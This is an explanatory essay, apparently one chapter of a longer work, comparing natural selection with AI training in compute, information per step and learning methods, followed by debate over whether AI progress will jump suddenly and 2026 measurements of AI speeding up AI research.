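The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was for the language model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a newer figure from a *New York Times* analysis, which put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice as much.

| Compared with GPT-6 Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Lifetime of brain activity, 10²⁴ | 1,000 times less |
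| Genome anchor, 3 × 10³³ | 3 million times more |
| Evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ | 100 trillion times more |

The evolution anchor is about 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second, the nervous systems of all animals would perform as much computation in 100 seconds as GPT-6 Astra's entire training, which took 10²⁷ FLOP. Language models can nevertheless write software and contribute to mathematical proofs, which would be inexplicable if training were only as efficient as natural selection. But the comparison makes training look more efficient than it is, because the models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. The 10²⁷ FLOP don't include any of the computation that went into producing that text.

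A training run of 10⁴¹ FLOP is also far out of reach. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a run would reach the evolution anchor in about 20 years. But present chips perform on the order of 10¹² FLOP per joule, so the run would use on the order of 10²⁹ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 25,000 years. If AI needed that much computation, developers would have to wait for far more efficient computers or far better algorithms.

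Cotra's compute requirements are for 2020 algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten, Epoch AI's data show training efficiency tripling each year. After six years of this, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is about 70 times Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. She associated transformative AI with world economic growth of about 30 percent a year. That growth has not happened, which counts against the lifetime anchor. The adjusted figure is still about 4,000 times smaller than the genome anchor and 100 billion times smaller than the evolution anchor.

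The error in Cotra's forecast also came mainly from algorithms. She expected them to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 percent. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI and wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's newer data, the median moved to 2030.

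The longest horizons now look less relevant as well. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra argues that few tasks inherently take a year. Most long software projects can be split into pieces that take weeks, so AI systems that can handle those pieces might complete much larger projects together. She doesn't apply this argument to her anchors, but it weakens the assumption that a model must learn from examples lasting months or years, which underlies the neural network anchor of 10³⁸ FLOP.

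In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median to 2040. In the 2026 essay, she writes that the forecasts she had made weeks earlier were too conservative, and gives a 10 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters have replaced the biological quantities with measurements of AI systems. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes how the original AI Futures Model estimated the computation needed for an automated programmer from the length of the tasks that existing models can complete.

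## Information gained per training step and per generation

Evolution's total computation is a poor guide to the computation AI training needs, partly because the two processes extract different amounts of information from each piece of experience. Natural selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves, while gradient descent calculates from each example how to adjust every parameter.

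### How gradient descent assigns blame

Suppose a language model is given "The capital of Peru is" and assigns a low probability to the next word, "Lima". The training program works backwards from the network's output to calculate how much a small change in each parameter would have reduced the loss. It then makes larger changes to the parameters with larger effects.

The backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards, however many parameters there are. Without it, the program would have to change one parameter at a time and rerun the model after each change, which would take a trillion runs for a trillion-parameter model.

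A trillion corrections calculated from the same model and the same few words can't add more information than those words contain, which is far less than a trillion bits. Gradient descent mainly saves computation, because it calculates what to change without trying the alternatives. Selection has to try them, and it takes many animals' lives to separate the effect of one gene from luck and the effects of all the other genes.

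### What a token supplies and what a model keeps

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how much information pretraining offers. Picking one token from a typical vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Taking into account how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. Once training is well under way, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, and each supplies about 3 bits. Some of those bits are useless. A stranger's phone number, for example, is unpredictable, and learning it doesn't help the model predict the next one.

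A model keeps only part of this. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random strings. The strings had no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 704 bits. The researchers measured the information stored in a model by how many fewer bits were needed to write down the strings with its help. As they added strings, the total rose until the model was full, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

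Other measurements differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate, measured with invented facts, of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Models might store more with longer or better training, so these figures are best read as lower limits.

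At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can hold 450 gigabytes. That is about 580 times the capacity of the human genome and 7,000 times that of the functional genome. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, it could hold 100 gigabytes, or about 1,600 times as much as the functional genome.

Ord checked his estimate against GPT-4, which he assumed had a trillion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. He counted about 30 bits per parameter, which gives 3 bits of storage per token, the same as the amount each token supplies. If only 3.6 bits per parameter are usable, the model could store only 0.36 bits per token, or about an eighth of the supply. At the same capacity per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 could store 0.017 bits per token.

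These are small fractions, but a training step covers a lot of text. If each step handles 10 million tokens, Llama 3 could have kept about 170,000 bits per step on average. The most generous calculation for human evolution allowed 600 bits per generation.

### At most one bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning usually gives much less information. Suppose a model attempts a problem, learns only whether it passed or failed, and has a probability p of passing. A pass is worth −log₂ p bits and happens with probability p. A failure is worth −log₂(1 − p) bits and happens with probability 1 − p. The average is

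H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The expected information from a pass-or-fail result is largest, at exactly one bit, when the model's probability of success is one half. A model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from another failure, but it would learn a lot from being told the right answer.

| Chance of passing | Bits from learning "pass" or "fail" | Bits from being told the answer |
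|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

The last row describes an untrained model guessing the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000. It would need about 100,000 tries to guess correctly a word it could have read. Pretraining raises the chance of passing enough to make the results informative.

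Attempts are also long. According to Ord, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens for each problem from a mathematics competition, and a later version wrote about 23,000. Since each attempt supplies at most one bit when graded only as right or wrong, the model gains less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt. He concludes that reinforcement learning offers between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. Scores for partial success could supply more than one bit per attempt, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few.

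Natural selection is limited in the same way. If each couple has four children and two survive to breed, each child has even odds of doing so, and the outcome supplies at most one bit. That outcome also affects all of the child's genes together, so a harmful gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Similarly, common training methods raise the probability of every token in a successful attempt, including any useless detours.

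A training step combines many attempts, each supplying up to one bit, just as a generation combines the bits from many children. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early version of R1 trained without human examples of reasoning, made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every step, so a step could supply up to 512 bits. That is close to the 600 bits per generation in the calculation for humans. Both numbers are upper limits, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the two processes can work with similar amounts of information.

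Reinforcement learning and natural selection still use that information differently. In reinforcement learning, the reward doesn't identify which token earned it, but the algorithm can calculate how each parameter affected the probability of each token. Natural selection involves no such calculation, so it depends on mutations that happen to be useful.

### How little reinforcement learning needs to store

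If each attempt supplies at most one bit, a model should need very little space to store what it learns from reinforcement learning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, tested this with adapters, which are small sets of new parameters added to a trained model whose original parameters stay fixed. One run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The smallest adapter had 3 million parameters, and it learned as well as a model that could change all 8 billion of its parameters. When the training used written examples instead, small adapters fell behind as they ran out of room.

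They predict that a small adapter could also reproduce the results of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose 5.3 million training attempts supplied at most one bit each. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of about 2 bits per adapter parameter on one model. At that rate, 3 million parameters would hold 6 million bits, slightly more than the 5.3 million needed.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). Their method adds fixed random patterns of change to a model and trains only a few numbers that set the strength of each pattern. With 13 such numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school-level word problems from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83 percent. The researchers suggest that worked solutions contain many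 irrelevant details, such as their wording, and that this kind of training doesn't separate them from the details that matter.

The training involved about 90,000 attempts and so could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 numbers that produced the improvement fit into 208 bits. In another comparison in the same paper, the model already scored 88 percent on these problems before the training, which suggests that part of the gain came from presenting answers in the expected form. But training the 13 numbers also raised the model's average over six sets of problems, most of them much harder, from 40 to 50 percent, while training all the parameters raised it to 55 percent.

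The 208 bits can't contain a method for doing mathematics, so the training must have selected or strengthened something already in the model from pretraining. The same training method worked less well on Llama models than on the Qwen models that gave these results, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

### A million attempts a day

Reinforcement learning and selection differ most in how often results arrive. Suppose developers run a million attempts a day. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's entire training would then take just over five days. At 512 attempts per step, the system would complete about 1,950 steps a day. The same number of human generations, at 25 years each, takes about 49,000 years. There have been roughly 250,000 generations since the human and chimpanzee lines split, and the system would complete that many steps in about 128 days.

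A training step is worth less than a generation in some respects. One attempt at a mathematics problem tests a narrow skill, while a human life tests thousands of abilities together. But this narrowness lets developers choose problems that the model solves about half the time, which give the most information, whereas the difficulty of surviving in nature isn't adjusted to suit the species.

The advantage shrinks for tasks whose results take a long time to arrive. If a model has to manage a project for a month before anyone can judge its work, each attempt is only 300 times as fast as a human generation. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who remarked that one bit a month is a slow way to make progress. Developers can get more bits per month by running many projects at the same time, but they still have to wait a month before the next step can build on the results.

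### Training language models by mutation and selection

It is possible to test whether selection is slow in itself by giving it a computer's clock speed. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from the 1970s, train networks without calculating any gradients:

1. Make N copies of the model and add different random noise to the parameters of each.
2. Let every copy attempt the task and give it a single score.
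3. Move the original model towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in those that did badly.

In symbols, if θ stands for the model's parameters, εᵢ for the noise added to copy i, Zᵢ for that copy's score relative to the average, and α for the size of the step, the update is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Most researchers expected evolution strategies to fail for large models because billions of parameters can be changed in so many directions. Earlier experiments had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with only a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues used just 30 copies to train seven language models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). The task, Countdown, is to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

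Evolution strategies improved the models' accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, versus 21 for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with others at the same question. In most cases, evolution strategies needed less than a fifth as many trials to reach the same accuracy. They raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1 to 14.4 percent, while no reinforcement learning method got it above 0.5 percent.

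Later studies suggest that evolution performs about as well as the competing method, rather than better. The table gives Countdown results from the first study and three later ones.

| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37% | 15% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53% | 56% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 79% | 75% |
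| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion parameters | 35% | 23% |

The top two rows use the same model, but GRPO's score is nearly four times as high in the second, so its poor result in the first study probably reflects how the researchers set it up. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO beat evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than five points, and that the two methods needed similar amounts of computation. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found evolution strategies slightly ahead on all four tasks after 300 rounds with 30 copies. If each round were a human generation of 25 years, 300 rounds would take 7,500 years.

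Evolution strategies also make many changes to a model that are unrelated to the task. Hoy and colleagues found that these methods moved a model's parameters about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO did. Most possible changes to a large model have no effect on a given task, so the scores contain no information about them and the random noise accumulates. Neutral mutations spread through a species in much the same way. This drift may do harm. After evolution strategies trained a model on four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO left it at 78.3. Abdi and colleagues saw a similar loss of earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cautions that nobody has shown that the drift causes the forgetting, since the evidence comes from a few tasks and small training sets.

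All these experiments began with pretrained models. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, tried the harder test of learning language from nothing, using up to 1,048,576 copies. To make so many copies practical, they built the noise for each table of parameters by multiplying two short lists of random numbers, so a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million. The largest population predicted text with a loss of 3.40 bits per letter, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by gradient descent on the same amount of data per step.

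Evolution scored better but used about 180 times as much computing time. The comparison also favors evolution, because the two networks had different designs and the gradient method was basic. Both results are poor, since good language models need only about one bit per letter. The experiment shows that selection can learn some language from random parameters, and that extra computation can make up for a shortage of data, but not that selection could produce a useful language model with a reasonable amount of computation.

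Mathematics explains part of this pattern. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if the noise is small enough, the average update approaches the one that gradient descent would calculate as the number of parameters grows. Selection of this kind therefore tends to move in the same direction as gradient descent, but it has to estimate that direction by trial. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), the variance of the estimate from a single copy grows in proportion to the number of parameters. For a table of a million parameters, it would take about a million copies to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. (Building the noise from two short lists adds only 0.4 percent to the variance.)

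Thirty copies can nevertheless be enough to adapt a pretrained model to a new task, probably because only a few kinds of change matter for its performance on that task. The experiment with 13 parameters also suggests this. Evolution strategies seem to be slow at training a model from scratch but fast at adapting one that has already learned most of what it needs.

They are also much more orderly than evolution in nature. The computer records every mutation, tests all the copies on the same questions, and combines the lessons from all of them into one model. Animals face different dangers from one another, many die by accident, and no offspring inherits from an entire population. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how efficient natural selection was. But they show that trial and error with a single score per individual can improve a system with billions of parameters within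 days, so the use of selection alone can't explain why evolution took so long.

### Useful and useless bits

Counting bits doesn't show how much a system has learned to do. The online essay *Information theory and FOOM* points out that about 64 percent of protein domains, the modules that make up proteins, evolved more than two billion years ago, before animals existed. By this measure, evolution added information more and more slowly while intelligence increased faster and faster. Protein domains are too narrow a measure, because protein-coding DNA makes up only about 15 percent of the functional genome. But a commenter on the essay gives a better reason to doubt that bits measure ability. Cutting up a working computer program and reassembling the pieces in random order produces something that has at least as many bits but does nothing useful.

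Storage can also be a misleading measure of information. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel noted that Llama 3 uses about 320 kilobytes of temporary storage for each token it is reading, 35 million times the space its parameters provide per token of training text. The token itself contains about 16 bits. The rest of the space holds what the model has calculated about the token and its context, in a form it can easily use. Karpathy compares this storage to a person's working memory, and what the parameters hold to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

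The value of a bit also depends on the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning often brings large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, even though it receives so few bits. It proposes that nearly all of those bits concern success at the task, while most of the bits in pretraining concern the exact choice of words. Training models to predict every token of their own successful attempts provides more bits but works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts, so the number of bits alone does not determine how fast models improve. The essay presents its explanation as speculative, but it fits the finding that training only 13 numbers can achieve more with rewards than with worked solutions.

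Ord suspects that reinforcement learning produces narrow abilities because it provides so few bits. DeepMind's programs for Go and Atari games became far better than people at the games they trained on, but learning one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically wanted the model to learn. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* largely agrees, but argues that pretraining doesn't generalise much further than reinforcement learning, and only appears to because its data are so varied.

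A few well-chosen bits can greatly improve a system only if it already has most of what it needs. Reinforcement learning that provides one bit per attempt can't teach a language from scratch, and 26 bytes would be useless to a network with random parameters. Natural selection has also mostly modified animals that could already survive and reproduce. The few megabytes of genetic difference between people and chimpanzees may have had a large effect because they altered a brain that could already see, remember and learn.

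## What copying, shared knowledge and deliberate design change

Young animals inherit their parents' genes but have to learn most other things for themselves. AI developers can keep everything a system has learned, train it on what people already know, and plan the next design. The view that AI must develop slowly assumes that developers can't give it human abilities much faster than natural selection produced them, so each of these differences counts against that view.

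### Copying a trained model

A network's weights are the values of its parameters after training, and they contain everything the network has learned. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and a copy of the network can do whatever the original can. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about two minutes.

AI has no genomic bottleneck, because developers pass on the trained network itself. People have no comparable way to pass on what they know. Landauer estimated that a person's lifetime memory holds about a billion bits. At ten bits per second, a parent would need nearly five years of waking hours to convey that much, even if the child missed and forgot nothing.

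Copying also lets many instances of a model learn together. In a large training run, copies of the model process different pieces of text at the same time, and the training program averages the changes calculated from each piece and applies the average to every copy. Every copy then benefits from text that only one of them processed, whereas a thousand students who have each read a different book can't combine their knowledge this way.

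But a copy has the same gaps and errors as the original, and the weights fit only a network of the same design. After a major change of design, developers usually start from random parameters. They can still pass on some knowledge through distillation, in which the new model trains on the old model's output. This is more like teaching than copying, though it is much faster than teaching a child.

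### Text as an inheritance

A physics textbook explains how the planets move without taking the reader through centuries of failed theories. A model trained on such books gets the results of human history without repeating it. It also benefits from human evolution, because text records how people reason and plan. Hsu proposed to avoid repeating evolution by emulating the brain it had already produced, but developers have instead trained models on what people have written.

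Part of evolution's long delay may be irrelevant to AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes suggests that culture was hard to start because early humans gained nothing from sharing ideas unless others listened, or from listening unless others had ideas to share. AI developers don't face this problem, because the ideas are already in libraries and on the internet.

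How much a model can gain from culture depends on what made people capable. According to *Culture, genes, and the human revolution*, researchers commonly assume that one or more mutations made modern human behaviour possible. The article asks whether the genetic changes were instead a consequence of cultural innovation. If culture came first, much of what separates modern people from their ancestors may be in the material that models train on, rather than in features of the brain that developers must find another way to supply.

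Text also leaves out skills that people rarely describe, such as keeping one's balance on a staircase. These are often the old, unconscious abilities that Moravec thought would be hardest for machines, which may be one reason robots have lagged behind chatbots.

### Design and selection

In a giraffe, the nerve that controls the voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart, and runs back up. The detour is several metres long. The route was short in fish-like ancestors, and each small lengthening of the neck stretched it. A direct route would have required several changes at once, and natural selection can't favour a change because it would make a later improvement possible.

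Engineers can replace a whole design at once. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Earlier language networks usually read text one word at a time, and the Transformer dropped this method. Within a few years, other researchers had adapted the Transformer to images. Evolution can't copy part of a mammal's eye into an octopus in this way.

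Natural selection can reuse working parts too. *Evolution is dumb and slow* notes that bacteria can take in DNA that has already proved useful in other bacteria. AI researchers often can't predict which change will help, so they try many. But they can choose what to try and read about experiments that failed elsewhere.

Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, also considers AI development closer to engineering than to evolution. She objects to biological metaphors mainly on ethical grounds, because engineers, unlike evolution, are responsible for what they build.

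Byrnes makes a more technical case. He defines the evolution analogy by three claims about how people will build AGI:

1. People will write an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one, as evolution searched for the brain's algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm will do most of the design work, so its programmers won't understand how the inner one works.
3. The inner algorithm will be the AGI, able to keep learning without the outer one, just as people can learn new things without further evolution.

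Byrnes doubts that all three will be true. He prefers to compare the genome with a program's code, childhood with training, and an adult with the trained network. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, so we can't estimate how long they will need from how long evolution took.

Byrnes's main evidence is the history of engineering. The Wright brothers studied soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines, and people designed all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks automated search works best for programs that are very complicated but quick to run, such as a network that labels pictures. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles but can take weeks to run.

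Slow tests would also limit an automated search. If each candidate had to learn for months before anyone could judge it, the search would gain only dozens of bits of information in a reasonable time, enough to adjust a few settings but probably not to invent a new algorithm. What the search found might also run slowly. A neural network can learn to sort a list, but it does so by multiplying large tables of numbers, while a programmer who knows that the system needs to sort can use a much faster routine.

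Language models have weakened parts of this case. Gradient descent has given them the ability to learn from text they are given, although nobody designed the details of how they do it. Byrnes knew GPT-3 had this ability but thought it too limited, partly because the model could take in only so much text at once. He also conceded that his argument was weakest against a system whose training supplied both knowledge and a way to extend it. Current models fit that description better than GPT-3 did, and they can write and run a sorting program when they need one.

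His conclusion about speed still holds whether people design the learning algorithm or gradient descent finds it, because neither process has to wait for generations of animals to live and die.

### Why Pope expects no second jump

People went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in about 100,000 years with much the same brains. Some AI researchers expect AI to make a similar jump, which they call a "sharp left turn": a sudden gain in ability across many fields. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the human jump is no evidence for this:

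1. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so a species can accumulate information mainly through its genes.
2. Learning within a lifetime is far faster than natural selection.
3. Human culture allowed some of that learning to pass from one generation to the next. Progress then sped up enormously, although the brain had changed little.
4. AI development already preserves what its systems learn. Developers train one large model instead of splitting their computation among millions of tiny ones.
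5. AI therefore has no comparable store of wasted learning to release, and the human jump gives no reason to expect another.

Pope supports the third premise with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

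This treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is hard to justify. Landauer's estimate allows a partial check. One ten-thousandth of a billion bits is 100,000 bits, while most of the calculations for natural selection give 1 to 600 bits per generation. Culture would then be about 170 to 100,000 times as fast. The share that culture preserves is still a guess, but Pope's premise holds even at the low end.

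The fourth premise may seem doubtful, because developers often train new models from scratch. Pope answers that each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If each run uses five times as much as the last, all the earlier runs together add up to

1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + … = 1/4

of the newest run, so reusing them perfectly would save little. He adds that developers don't spend most of their computation on testing designs. OpenAI, for example, predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

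Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, which he says could happen if AI contributes to AI research or collects new data to train itself. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture.

### Replies to Pope

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), finds these two routes very similar to culture, because people also improve how they train one another and produce better material for the next generation to learn from. Mowshowitz sees no reason why research should not become many times faster if AI could do a researcher's work at machine speed and in many copies. AI might take over the work gradually, but a change spread over a few years would still be abrupt by historical standards.

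Mowshowitz also argues that the human case is some evidence about how AI will develop. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, people would take that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, so the sudden rise that did happen should make a sudden rise in AI seem somewhat more likely.

Pope replied that the human jump was almost certain once culture could accumulate, whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump. In his view, because the jump was equally likely either way, it is not evidence for such a tendency.

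That is correct if Pope's explanation of the human jump is complete. But suppose the explanation has only a 50 percent chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, the jump would have happened only if the general tendency exists. The jump is then twice as likely if the tendency exists as it is if the tendency doesn't. Someone who had thought the tendency 20 percent likely should raise that to 33 percent. So if we moderately doubt Pope's history, human evolution is weak evidence for a jump in AI.

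One reason for such doubt is that songbirds learn from adults and young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching others, yet neither has built a civilisation. One possible answer is that these animals pass on a fairly fixed amount of knowledge, so each generation gets the same advantage as the last. Human culture can keep growing, but nobody knows exactly what allowed it to start. A commenter on Pope's essay also notes that human progress sped up again with farming, which Pope's account of the first jump does not explain.

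Byrnes raises a different objection in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Cultural progress needs people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Byrnes thinks Pope's argument covers mainly the sharing. The public models of early 2025 could absorb human ideas and produce new ones, but they had no lasting way to discard their mistakes and build on their successes. An AI that could do all of this might go far beyond human knowledge, a change that Pope's comparison leaves out.

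Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper will know more mathematics after a month, even without new data. Byrnes says they rely on "discernment", a sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together. This sense improves with practice. If AI gained discernment, its progress could speed up, even though it has had access to human culture all along.

Other readers have asked whether newer models make the comparison with evolution relevant again. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and training may then reward only the result, much as natural selection acts on a whole life. Someone replying to Pope pointed out that developers can also train the model on the reasoning itself, whereas animals cannot pass their experiences to their offspring through genes. The model also keeps its earlier training when it starts a new problem.

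### Progress in 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are 14 months apart, which is about a twentieth of a human generation.

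A single test can be misleading because many of its problems may become solvable at about the same time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete by how long those tasks take people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double about every seven months but has doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models. This raises the yearly increase from about threefold to about tenfold, although the essay warns that the change could be an artefact.

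METR later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

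The estimate depends on the method. The table compares the results of several analyses, listed in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), with a similar measurement from Google DeepMind.

| Measurement | Current pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | about 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
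| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Google DeepMind's index since April 2026 | 1.3 times, not statistically significant |

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The speed-up is also harder to see in public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The index might exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

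Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 found no significant speed-up in its AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the figures. The company's index, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points a month before April and by 0.118 points a month from April onward, a difference that could be due to chance. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. The company attributed the strong results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to investment and computing power.

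These findings are closer than they appear. Google DeepMind's increase of about 30 percent is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and six months of data may be too little to detect a change of that size.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress. But Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also credited decisions made six or seven months earlier and said there had been no sudden change. An executive's interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, but this one covers newer models.

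Doubling the pace is a large change for an industry that was already moving quickly, but it is tiny compared with Pope's 100,000-fold estimate for culture. The record so far fits Pope's expectation that AI's help with research would speed up progress without a sudden jump, though it can't rule out a later one. In the comments on Byrnes's 2025 essay, one reader was optimistic that abilities would continue to grow fairly smoothly. Byrnes objected that not having seen a jump so far is a poor reason to expect none in future.

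### Beyond what people already know

Much of this progress could come from catching up with what people already know. A model can learn calculus quickly because people have worked it out and written it down. Once it has caught up, it has to make discoveries to improve further, and those may come much more slowly.

The history of science partly supports this worry. *Information theory and FOOM* cites estimates that the raw output of science doubles every 10 to 15 years, while important knowledge took 50 to 100 years to double between 1600 and 1940. These rates imply that each doubling of important knowledge required 10 to 1,000 times as much raw output. The figures are rough, and a commenter objects that people often recognise a discovery's importance only decades later. Still, a large increase in research effort may produce a much smaller increase in discoveries.

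Mathematics now offers a direct test. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that, as far as he knew, AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. By the end of November 2026, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and AI had written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. These proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number computed from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

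Scott Aaronson describes those proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), along with a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The three researchers who published the algorithm wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the algorithm.

AI has also disproved something computer scientists had long assumed, that no program could check whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero in much less than n² steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The practical saving is negligible, but the model could not have copied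 the result from existing papers.

These results show that AI can go beyond human knowledge, and that in mathematics it has done so soon after catching up. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof requires no laboratory and a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Byrnes had already pointed out that AI could use such checks to improve at mathematics, and that law, economics and military strategy have no equivalent.

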